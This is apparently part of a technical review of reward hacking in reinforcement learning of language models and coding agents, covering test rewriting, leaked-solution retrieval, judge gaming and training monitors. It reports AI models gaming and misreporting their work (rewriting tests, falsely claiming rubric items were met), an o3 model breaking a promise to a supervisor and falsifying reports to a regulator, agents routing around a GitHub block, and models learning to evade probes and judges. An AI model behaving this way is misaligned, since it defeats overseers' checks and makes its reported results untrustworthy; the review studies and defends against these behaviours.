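To study how exploits spread, researchers need a test with a known flaw and an exact way to tell which answers solve the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides both in an arithmetic game, where the model must reach a target by combining given numbers, using each one once. One Python file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and a second file holds the test. The model can change both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. Training rewards any pass, while a separate calculation on the original puzzle records whether the model solved it.

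OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions for other models to imitate, and it sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. The team kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, nearly 190, were exploits. This filter couldn't remove them because the exploits passed the test too.

The team first trained eight models by online RL alone. Only two learned to exploit the files, and the rest got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned the models that had not learned to exploit the files on the 15,599 solutions and repeated the RL. These models showed almost no exploits when RL began, so an audit at that point would have found little. During RL, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B came to exploit the files in 80–90% of their answers, and in over 96% at the final test. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

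The models that went straight to RL also hadn't seen the 15,400 honest solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 1.2% that were exploits. A second experiment isolates it better. The team fine-tuned three small models on sets of exactly 2,000 solutions, replacing honest ones with exploits to make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set. The table gives the approximate share of answers that used an exploit once that share had levelled off during RL.

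| Model | 5% exploits in the data | 10% or 20% exploits in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

More exploits in the data made the models start exploiting earlier, and made two of the three exploit more often by the end. But Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that learned to exploit the files from RL alone, did so in about 60% of answers, more often than after fine-tuning on any of these mixtures. The honest solutions may have made it exploit less by teaching it to solve more puzzles. The comparison is rough because the 60% comes from a final test and the other figures come from training.

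Imitation also affected which exploit the models used. When Qwen2.5-7B cheated after fine-tuning and RL, it rewrote the test almost every time. It had apparently learned this from its teacher, o4-mini, which had sometimes done the same. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone, found a different exploit and always changed the target instead.

Khalifa and colleagues also report that the behavior appeared in ordinary programming exercises, where models copied expected values from the visible tests into their code. Although the two files imitate an agent's working environment, the model appears to write each solution in a single response. An agent working over many turns would have more opportunities to tamper with a test, but it could also run the test, see why its solution failed and fix the solution.

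### When the data contains no exploits

A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini suggests that removing every exploit before training may not prevent exploitation if the remaining answers still contain the reasoning that leads to exploits.

The researchers gave the model programming problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one. In a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before the user's request, they told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this. The model wrote such special cases in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, used a model judge to remove any remaining exploits, and inspected the result by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the system prompt.

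After fine-tuning, the model exploited the tests more often on new problems of the same kind. Exploiting fell when the researchers kept the original prompt during fine-tuning. Removing the prompt increased exploiting nearly as much as ordinary training on only exploits.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest code. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered adding a condition to get around the incorrect values and then wrote the correct function. The prompt had given the model a reason to think about this, but training without the prompt taught it to bring up the idea unasked, and on new problems it sometimes acted on it.

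One objection readers raised to the published results was that the most suspicious passages might not be typical. The researchers responded with the percentages above and ten random answers, most of which did not look suspicious. Exploits that the filter missed are also unlikely to explain the results, because the same kind of filtered data reduced exploiting when the researchers kept the prompt in place.

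Another objection was that filtering changes the mix of problems. If the filter removes problems where exploits are likely, the closest thing to exploiting on the remaining problems may be talking about exploits without using one, and training would reinforce that. The researchers replied that with ten samples per problem, they could often keep an honest answer even where exploits were common. This reduces the bias but may not remove it, because a problem still drops out if all ten samples are exploits.

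The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, but it also appeared when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. It therefore can't depend entirely on hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up. The experiment covered single answers in one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their tests today, because it depends on removing a prompt that encouraged exploits.

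### What the model learns before online RL

A milder form of the same mismatch occurs when a teacher model writes examples using information the student won't have. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended questions about health and science. A judge model scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted list of things the answer should contain. The researchers compared two ways of preparing a model for online RL on these scores.

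In the first, a larger teacher reads the question and the rubric and writes an answer, and the student learns to imitate it from the question alone. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer. At each token, the teacher, which can see the rubric, gives its probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

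Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the rubric and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. The student therefore gets advice about its own sentences, including its mistakes, instead of a finished answer to copy.

After 600 steps of RL on a set of science questions, the model that had started with imitation often claimed to have met the rubric instead of meeting it. In one answer to a physics problem, the model wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and contained the full derivation, and the judge gave it full marks. A search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers, compared with 1.7% for the model that had started with distillation.

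When the judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to ignore such claims, the first model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404 out of 1. The second model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but it could not have fallen much further because the judge regraded just 1.7% of its answers. A different judge regraded every answer under similar instructions, which allows a better comparison. The table gives its scores on the science questions.

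| Preparation before RL | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| Imitation | 0.682 | 0.815 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.735 | 0.829 |

Distillation still leads, but by much less than in the first regrading. How much damage the exploit does seems to depend on the judge or on which stage of training the team tested. Imitation before RL was still better than no preparation, so the exploit didn't cancel what the model had learned.

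The mismatch over the rubric can't by itself explain the difference between the two methods, because both teachers saw the rubric. Imitation also made the student's outputs less varied, which may leave RL with fewer honest alternatives to explore. Wang, Shi and colleagues caution that they haven't shown this to be the cause. These results all concern single answers, but agent developers also often follow imitation with online RL.

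Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious DPO stage made later online training less safe, though developers might expect the opposite. In DPO, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference, where a learned reward model should be more reliable. The team trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on pairs of chatbot answers at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each version online against the average score of three small reward models and measured each version's real accuracy on school maths problems.

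The paper measures damage by dividing the reward models' score and real accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the gap between them over the steps where it is positive. The total was 31.1 at $\beta=0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta=1$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.38$. The paper proposes that a large $\beta$ narrows the model's outputs, which online training then pushes into the reward models' blind spots.

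The evidence for this is weak. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The gap was negative for most of training, so the reward models' score had mostly risen less than accuracy, whereas exploitation would make it rise more. $\beta$ also set the strength of a penalty during the online stage, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. The three models' outputs were almost equally varied after DPO, and the most cautious model's outputs became slightly more varied during online training. In theory, a larger $\beta$ should preserve the reference model's variety, because it brings the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in DPO's ideal solution closer to 1. This result therefore gives developers little reason to lower $\beta$, but it doesn't show that a high $\beta$ protects against exploits either.

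### When honest reward is scarce

An exploit should spread fastest on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this with two small models, Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the models permission to rewrite the tests for LeetCode programming puzzles but didn't tell them to use it. During training with GRPO, code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

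On medium and hard puzzles, both models went through the same three phases in all five training runs. For roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests still contained checks that their own code failed. They then mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the puzzles. From about step 25, having had few honest successes, they returned to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements, which can't fail. This exploit dominated the rest of training.

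By step 20, the models had abandoned only a version of the exploit that didn't work, but a developer who stopped watching then would have concluded that they had given up exploiting the tests altogether.

Wu and Tang tested whether the models returned to the exploit because they earned too little reward for honest solutions. When they switched to easy and medium puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return. Then, still using the easier puzzles, they limited how many correct answers could influence each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to the exploit sooner. This second test is stronger because it changed only the amount of honest reward and kept the puzzles and models the same.

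Filtering out tasks that are far beyond the agent, as was done for River-8B, may therefore remove false passes and also leave fewer tasks on which an exploit is the only reliable source of reward. The evidence for this second benefit comes from small models that wrote single answers and had more control over their tests than developers would normally allow.

The proposed remedy uses the model's internal activity. Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with programming and differed only in whether somebody took an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then checked it on the other 20. During training, they measured how far each answer's activations pointed in this direction. Exploits scored higher than other answers 97% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For directions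 based on unrelated qualities such as formality, the figure was 51–57%.

The method subtracts a penalty from the reward before GRPO compares the attempts:

$$r_i'=r_i-\alpha\max(z_i,0)$$

Here $z_i$ is how many standard deviations attempt $i$'s shortcut score lies above the group's average, and $\alpha$ is 2. Attempts with below-average scores get no bonus, so the model can't earn extra reward just by lowering its shortcut score.

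Because the penalty is relative to the group, it should work best while exploits are rare. Suppose that in a group of eight, all exploits have the same shortcut score and all honest answers share a lower score. A successful exploit would normally earn 3.5, and honest code that compiles but fails would earn 0.5.

| Exploits in the group | $z$ for each exploit | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
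| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −1.8 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | 2.7 |

If only one attempt uses an exploit, that attempt scores well below an honest failure, but once half the attempts use it, they again score above an honest failure. The penalty is therefore better suited to stopping an exploit early than to reversing one that has already spread.

Wu and Tang report that their method suppressed exploits more reliably than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it wrote. They also found that ordinary RL left the direction nearly unchanged, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty. A model trained to lower its shortcut score might learn to represent the exploit differently. They acknowledge that this particular flaw also has an easier solution, which is to stop the model from editing its tests.

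### Seeking reward as a general habit

A model that rewrites one test file may have learned a narrow trick, or it may have learned to look for whatever earns reward. The second would matter more because it could carry over to environments with flaws nobody has found yet. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

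Reward-seeking and exploiting a check can occur separately. A coding agent that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may be following a learned rule without considering how anyone will grade it. A reward-seeking agent may behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and during that time its results look the same as those of an agent that cares about the task.

To separate the two, the team changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward one style of Python code (list comprehensions) while developers want another (for-loops). The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

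$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses feature $f$ instead of its opposite. In the first term the grader ($G$) prefers $f$ and the developers ($D$) prefer the opposite, and in the second term they swap. If the first copy used list comprehensions 75% of the time and the second 25%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers would have a negative gap. A model with a fixed preference for one style would have a gap of zero, however strong the preference.

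The team applied this to several stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3 model, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to every preference it read about.

The late model's honesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it couldn't complete without that tool. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more than they had at the early stage. The result was similar in another test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The promise test is the closest of these to ordinary agent work because it involves using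 a tool, whereas the style tests only measure how the model writes code.

The team checked the measure on models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards. That version had an average gap of 86 points on the list-comprehension test, compared with 33 for the original. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the habit less thoroughly. The team also trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gaps favoured the party it had learned to please.

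These checks are good evidence that the measure detects reward-seeking. The upward trend comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how much reward-seeking other runs produce or which part of the training caused the increase.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. The paper tests the framework on several RL pipelines. If developers could measure these pressures, they could change the part of training that favours an unwanted trait instead of only penalising the behaviour once it appears.

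*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that training on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an agent trains in 100 environments, each with a different flaw in its check. A trick that works in one environment earns extra reward in 1% of attempts, but a habit of working out what the check accepts could earn it in all of them. In the paper's model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough.

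This complicates the usual argument for varied training data. Varied defects may have done less harm in the River-8B experiment, but they could also encourage the general habit of looking for flaws. Researchers would need to test this on agents.

### Comparing turn-level and whole-episode training

Apart from the o3 work, these experiments trained models on single answers. None of them tested whether agents exploit a check more often after preference training on single turns or after training on whole episodes. The shopping example suggests the difference could be large.

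In that example, the agent checks the product page in 10% of attempts, and 80% of those pass. It buys from the padded listing in 1%, and 95% of those pass. In the other 89% it buys the first hit without checking, and 30% of those pass. Buying from the padded listing, which is the exploit, therefore makes up 2.7% of the successful episodes and the same share of the preferred episodes in random pairs.

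To build turn-level pairs, developers could start from a failed blind purchase, sample different actions and keep those that pass. The exploit would make up 11% of the kept actions, about four times its share in the whole-episode pairs. But the share of careful checks would also rise fourfold, from 22% to 89%, so turn-level training might speed up learning of both by a similar factor. The exploit passes slightly more often, so which one the agent ends up favoring could depend on how many rounds developers run.

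A direct test could use a version of the Countdown task in which an agent opens files, edits them and runs the tests over several turns. Researchers could restore any earlier state and check exactly whether the agent had solved the original puzzle. They would collect attempts from one model and set the share of exploits among the passing attempts to 0%, 1% or 5%. From the same puzzles, they would build equal numbers of whole-episode pairs and branch-tested turn pairs, and the same model would write both sides of each pair. They would train separate copies of the model with the same DPO settings and several random seeds.

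The two methods should be compared at the same rate of real success, since whichever learns faster may simply reach the exploit sooner. Each copy should also go through a short period of online RL before the final measurement, because the contaminated models in the Countdown-Code experiment showed almost no exploits after fine-tuning, and most of the difference between them appeared only once RL began.

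## Finding and blocking exploits during training

In the Countdown puzzles, an exact calculation shows which answers are exploits. Developers of practical agents rarely have such a calculation, so they have to rely on less direct signs.

### What developers found in their own runs

Staff at the AI company Poolside found that a coding model in training had gained about 20 points over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in the SWE-bench family. Its score of roughly 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the team suspected an exploit because no other benchmark showed the same jump. Each task gave the agent a project as it stood before a bug was fixed, but the project's stored history still contained the later fix. The agent searched that history and read the fix.

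Poolside removed the later history, then read more episodes and found further exploits. The agent also looked for the original project on GitHub. After GitHub was blocked, it tried web archives and package registries.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports similar behaviour during model development. Agents that had to repair an old version of a program installed a newer release, downloaded the corrected file or looked up the original discussion of the bug. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also reports that its agent used a project's history to find the reference solution.

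*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one early run, agents recovered existing code in 12.3% of all episodes and 42.8% of rewarded episodes on tasks to build a software feature. The code came from build folders, package archives, caches and spare copies of the source. To block such exploits, the team deleted these and protected the test files from changes.

In two other cases the weak point was a model judge. The code-like messages that got past the judge in *Gaia2*, mentioned earlier, came from search tasks, where the judge decides the outcome from a single message to the user. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a second check on the message's style. The resulting success check reached 99% precision on 450 hand-labelled episodes. Those episodes came from ordinary runs of various models, so the figure doesn't show how well the check would resist exploits by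 another agent in training.

The judge for Zhang and colleagues' office tasks was too lenient about invalid tool calls. One episode earned the full reward even though the system had rejected 90 malformed calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, every office episode in the batch contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed. The team restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a small penalty for each format error, and later with a tighter limit on turns, but training collapsed again both times. Training stabilized only when the first malformed call ended the episode with no reward.

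### Closing leaks before training

A leaked solution is easiest to remove before any agent has earned a reward from it. Xiaomi deletes all project history after the starting point, along with build logs, leftover patches, compiled copies and caches that might contain the solution. It keeps the third-party packages the agent needs to build the program. It also restricts network access and tells the agent not to retrieve existing solutions.

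Blocking the network isn't always possible. Poolside found that some tasks require downloads and agents have good reasons to read the source code of other projects. Telling agents not to copy solutions reduced the exploits but didn't end them. The instruction also made clear what counted as cheating, so the developers could fairly penalise it.

Removing leaked information can make an exploit less effective even when agents keep trying it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that agents still searched project history in 21% of episodes after the Qwen team had removed the later entries. Those episodes passed 56.6% of the time, slightly below the overall rate of 60.0%. Agents retrieved finished solutions from elsewhere in only 4.3% of episodes, but 72.3% of these passed. These are correlations, and agents may search more on tasks they find difficult, but the pass rates suggest that solutions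 available elsewhere still needed attention.

Developers can then have a separate agent attack the cleaned environments. Xiaomi gave its attacking agent examples of known exploits and told it to look for new ones. Each round exposed further weaknesses, and the team repeated the cycle until the agent found no working exploit in any environment. During the training that followed, confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of episodes. This figure reflects the combined effect of the cleaning, the attacks and a correction to the reward, and it leaves out any exploits the grader missed.

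An audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) suggests that many public tasks need hardening against exploits. Three leading models, which couldn't see the code of the success checks, tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. They passed 409 tasks (22%) this way. A model judge separated exploits from real solutions, and a manual review of 49 of the exploitable environments found no mistakes in its judgments.

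The success check also needs protection, because it often runs code that the agent wrote. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) rebuilds each program from its source instead of trusting a finished file left by the agent, and runs it under a user account that can't write the reward. Where the official tests are public, it adds altered versions whose correct outputs the agent has never seen. It also includes test programs that should stop with an error, so that an interpreter that ignores every error will fail.

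### Monitoring the run

A sudden gain on one benchmark is a useful warning of an exploit, as it was at Poolside, but only when the other benchmarks don't have the same leak. Zhang and colleagues found the same kinds of leaks in their training tasks and in two of their test benchmarks. An agent that learned to search for leftover code could have improved on all of them at once.

Developers therefore also need to read successful episodes. If 2% of them are exploits, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The reader still has to recognise the exploit, which can be difficult. One Poolside agent looked up a small graphics program while solving a related problem and took ideas from it without copying. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an ordinary engineering skill.

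The Qwen team made this reading routine. A monitor searches each episode's commands, network requests and edits for known exploits, such as opening the original fix, and training penalises any matches. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent reads a sample that favours episodes that passed or that triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new exploit to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

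| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no flagged behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with flagged behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points, while the rate of unflagged passes rose by 20 points. A developer who looked only at the benchmark score would have chosen the wrong model. However, the first two rows of the table rely on the same monitor that was used in training. If the agent learned exploits that the monitor doesn't recognise, the table would count passes that used them as legitimate.

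### Discarding or penalising a flagged episode

In online RL, developers can discard a flagged episode so that it doesn't directly affect the update, or they can subtract a penalty from its reward. Suppose a GRPO group has eight attempts: two honest successes, four honest failures and two exploits that pass the check. An attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The table's first three columns show the credit when the monitor catches both exploits. The last column shows the average credit of the two exploits when the monitor misses one.

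| Response to a flagged exploit | Honest success | Honest failure | Exploit | Exploits on average, one missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Discard it | +1.41 | −0.71 | none | +0.58 |
| Subtract 1 (same as a failure) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.26 |
| Subtract 2 | +1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 | −0.38 |

Discarding caught exploits can't offset the reward for missed ones, because it doesn't penalize any exploits. A large penalty for caught exploits can, but it also increases the incentive to avoid the monitor. With a penalty of 2, a missed exploit gets +1.13 and a caught one gets −1.89. With discarding, the missed exploit gets +1.15 and the caught one gets nothing.

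An early experiment compared penalizing flagged episodes with discarding them. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was trained on LeetCode puzzles, where it could replace the function that tested its code. Each set-up had three runs with different random seeds. Without intervention, the trained model exploited the flaw in 79% of test answers. With perfect labels, penalties reduced this to about zero and discarding to 0.9%, and both models solved more puzzles than one trained without the flaw. With imperfect monitors, the exploit rate passed 20% in four of the runs that discarded episodes and in one that used penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, discarding reduced honest performance by about two percentage points less than penalties did.

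Even with perfect labels, exploits slowly increased under discarding. The labels covered only successful exploits, so the model could still earn rewards for correct solutions that also replaced the test, and it did so increasingly often. *HACKTRACE* (2026) argues that training monitors should recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed, which would address this problem. Such monitors would also catch early versions of an exploit that don't yet work, like those Wu and Tang saw before their models returned to rewriting tests.

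Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, ran a larger test on the same kind of puzzles, with ten seeds per set-up and twice as many training steps. Their monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Most runs still learned the exploit despite a penalty from either monitor. In the earlier experiment, a probe with a penalty had prevented the exploit in all three runs. The results differ partly because the earlier probe was trained on examples of the same exploit, and the later one was trained on other data. Results from three seeds can also be misleading when a run tends either to avoid an exploit or to adopt it almost completely.

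### How monitor errors affect training

Let $p$ be the success rate of honest attempts, $d$ the share of exploits that the monitor flags and $e$ the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. Let $\lambda$ be the penalty as a multiple of the reward for success. An exploit that always passes earns $1-\lambda d$ on average, and an honest attempt earns $p-\lambda e$. Honest work therefore pays better when

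$$\lambda(d-e)>1-p$$

In Wong and colleagues' puzzles, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when exploits began to spread. With $\lambda=1$, a monitor that correctly classifies 90% of honest attempts and 90% of exploits meets the condition, because 0.8 is more than 0.65. A monitor that is right 70% of the time on both reaches only 0.4, so it doesn't meet the condition.

The formula treats errors as random, but real monitors make errors that a model can learn. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors by flipping correct labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

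During training against the judge, exploits gained features that made them look innocent. The share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with labelled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was less accurate on exploits with these features, but the correlations were very weak, so no single feature explains its failure. Three other judges that were not used in training also became much less accurate on the resulting answers, so a second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had done about equally well beforehand.

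When a probe was used to detect exploits, the model first used exploits that the probe already missed. Once these were common, the model's activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score. Discarding the answers that the probe flagged prevented this shift, but not the exploits it had missed from the start. Discarding answers flagged by a judge had no benefit.

Stronger penalties suppressed exploits better but also increased the shift in activations. At the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs produced a model that got almost every answer wrong.

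Easier tasks help by raising $p$. If a monitor is equally accurate on exploits and honest attempts and $\lambda=1$, its accuracy must be above $1-p/2$ to meet the condition. On Wong and colleagues' hardest set of puzzles, where honest attempts succeeded 20% of the time at the start of training, that threshold is 90%. On their easiest set, where 49% succeeded, it is about 76%. Without a monitor, the agent learned the exploit in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest.

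The team then combined easier tasks, a more sensitive monitor and either a stronger judge with penalties or a probe with discarding. On medical questions, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, both versions reduced the exploit by more than 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The probe version lowered performance by 1.2 points, while the judge version did not lower it.

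In a biography task, where the model could raise its score by inventing details, the judge version reduced the exploit by 86 points, but the probe version reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 30% of the exploits as they emerged. With this probe, easier tasks and discarding made the problem slightly worse.

### Changing the prompt between sampling and training

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes another approach, which leaves the reward unchanged. The model answers under a prompt that discourages an exploit, and developers then train it as if it had answered a prompt that permits the exploit. Any exploit that still occurs looks like something the user allowed, so the model has less reason to learn it as a default. Training on the honest answers teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission to cheat.

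The method reduced exploits in four settings: writing code for specific faulty tests, replacing the function that tests the code, flattering users, and satisfying a scoring rule at the expense of a useful answer. The GPT-4o-mini experiment described earlier made the opposite change. It removed a prompt that had encouraged exploits, and exploits became more common. Together, the results are good evidence that the mismatch between the two prompts matters in both directions.

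The swap probably has drawbacks. The model trains on text that it might rarely write under the second prompt, which makes online updates less reliable. Developers also have to know roughly which exploit to discourage. The success check still rewards any remaining exploits, so the method doesn't replace fixing a known leak.

In a related method, inoculation prompting, the model sees the permissive prompt during both sampling and training, and developers remove it afterwards. The prompt's wording can matter a lot. Khalifa and colleagues told two models exactly how to override the Countdown test, and both did so in nearly all answers during training but almost never once the instruction was removed. In the three-seed LeetCode experiment, protection was uneven. Some runs kept the exploit almost completely, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. An agent that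 exploits nearly every task during training also gets little practice at solving them.

### Predicting when an exploit will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the risk of exploits before a full training run. They define the onset of exploiting as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. The share of exploits before training predicts the onset poorly, and some models that started with a higher share took longer to reach it.

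SimHack simulates training without running a language model. For each task, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and any other answer. At each step, it samples answers from these probabilities and then updates them for all tasks:

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities, $B_t$ is the batch of sampled answers, and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the term $\beta$ adds new ones. Deng and colleagues fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to real training runs, so an exploit on one task can make exploits on other tasks more likely, as it does in real training.

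The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of each plan gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between seeds. The simulator also ranked the plans well, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

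Deng and colleagues used it to choose among orders for the training tasks. In real runs, the four chosen orders delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard ones. Starting with the easiest tasks made the onset earlier, perhaps because it left the hardest tasks for the end, when the model had few honest successes to compete with the exploit. This fits with Wong and colleagues' finding that easier tasks help, if developers spread them through the whole run. Sampling more answers per task also made the onset earlier.

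SimHack has so far handled only two known flaws in LeetCode tasks, both of which the team could detect. It also needs earlier runs on the same pool of tasks. Developers could use it to compare training plans when they know of a flaw they can't fully remove, but they can't use it to find unknown flaws.

### Applying the safeguards to preference pairs

None of these experiments trained agents on preference pairs, so the advice for DPO is inferred from how the method works. The basic rule is that an exploit must never be the preferred member of a pair. In Zhang and colleagues' early run, random pairing would have made an exploit the preferred member in about 43% of pairs, because exploits made up that share of the rewarded episodes.

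Developers can correct stored pairs before training on them, which is an advantage over online RL. After repairing a leak or a success check, they can rerun the check on the saved final states and relabel old attempts. They can also search the saved commands for uses of the leak, because a copied solution will still pass the repaired check. The preferred episodes are worth reading first, particularly on tasks where the pass rate has just jumped.

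When a monitor flags a passing episode, developers can drop it or use it as the rejected example in a preference pair. The choice depends on how common exploits are. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest successes.

| Exploits among passing episodes | Honest episodes among those flagged | Exploits left after dropping flagged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 7% | 7% |
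| 10% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 85% | 0.1% |

When exploits are common, most flagged episodes should be rejected, and dropping them still leaves many exploits among the successful episodes. But most flagged episodes are legitimate when exploits are rare, so rejecting them would train the agent against good work. Dropping them removes only about 5% of the legitimate successes. A sensible policy is to drop an episode on suspicion and reject it only after a person or a separate test confirms the exploit.

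Using a confirmed exploit as the rejected episode in a DPO pair makes the exploit less likely, whereas leaving it out of training only avoids reinforcing it. The preferred episode should be an honest success on the same task. Pairing the exploit with an honest failure would also discourage it, but would make the failed attempt more likely.

Building a preference pair at the turn where the exploit began avoids penalising the useful work before it, such as locating the faulty file. Xiaomi took early episodes in which its model had exploited a leak, had the model revise the turn where its reasoning went wrong, and trained it on the corrected versions. The same turns could also be used for DPO, with the original as the rejected action and the revision as the preferred one, if a branch rollout shows that the revision can lead to an honest success.

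Even a well-built pair may teach the wrong distinction. If the agent announces that it will look for the published fix, DPO can lower its loss by making the announcement less likely, even if the agent still searches. Missed exploits can spread over repeated rounds, so developers should read a fresh sample of winners each round, including some that the monitor marked as safe.

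## Checking that a higher benchmark score reflects skill

After training, developers usually run the agent on a benchmark and compare its score with the score before training. A higher score may reflect skill, but it may also come from chance or from a learned shortcut that also works on the benchmark. A gain from chance tends to shrink when developers repeat the test, and a gain from a shortcut disappears when they remove the shortcut. A gain in skill should remain after both checks, and at least some of it should carry over to environments unlike those used in training.

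### Gains that come from chance

If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CSO scored 49.5% on 103 GAIA questions. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.495\times0.505/103}\approx0.049$, or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 59%. IPR scored 44.6% on the same questions. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 7 points, which is larger than the 4.9-point gap. CSO's 13.6-point lead over imitation is about twice its standard error. Li and colleagues also recommend trying five alternatives per turn, partly because the agent scored 49.6% with five and 46.6% with three, a difference of three questions.

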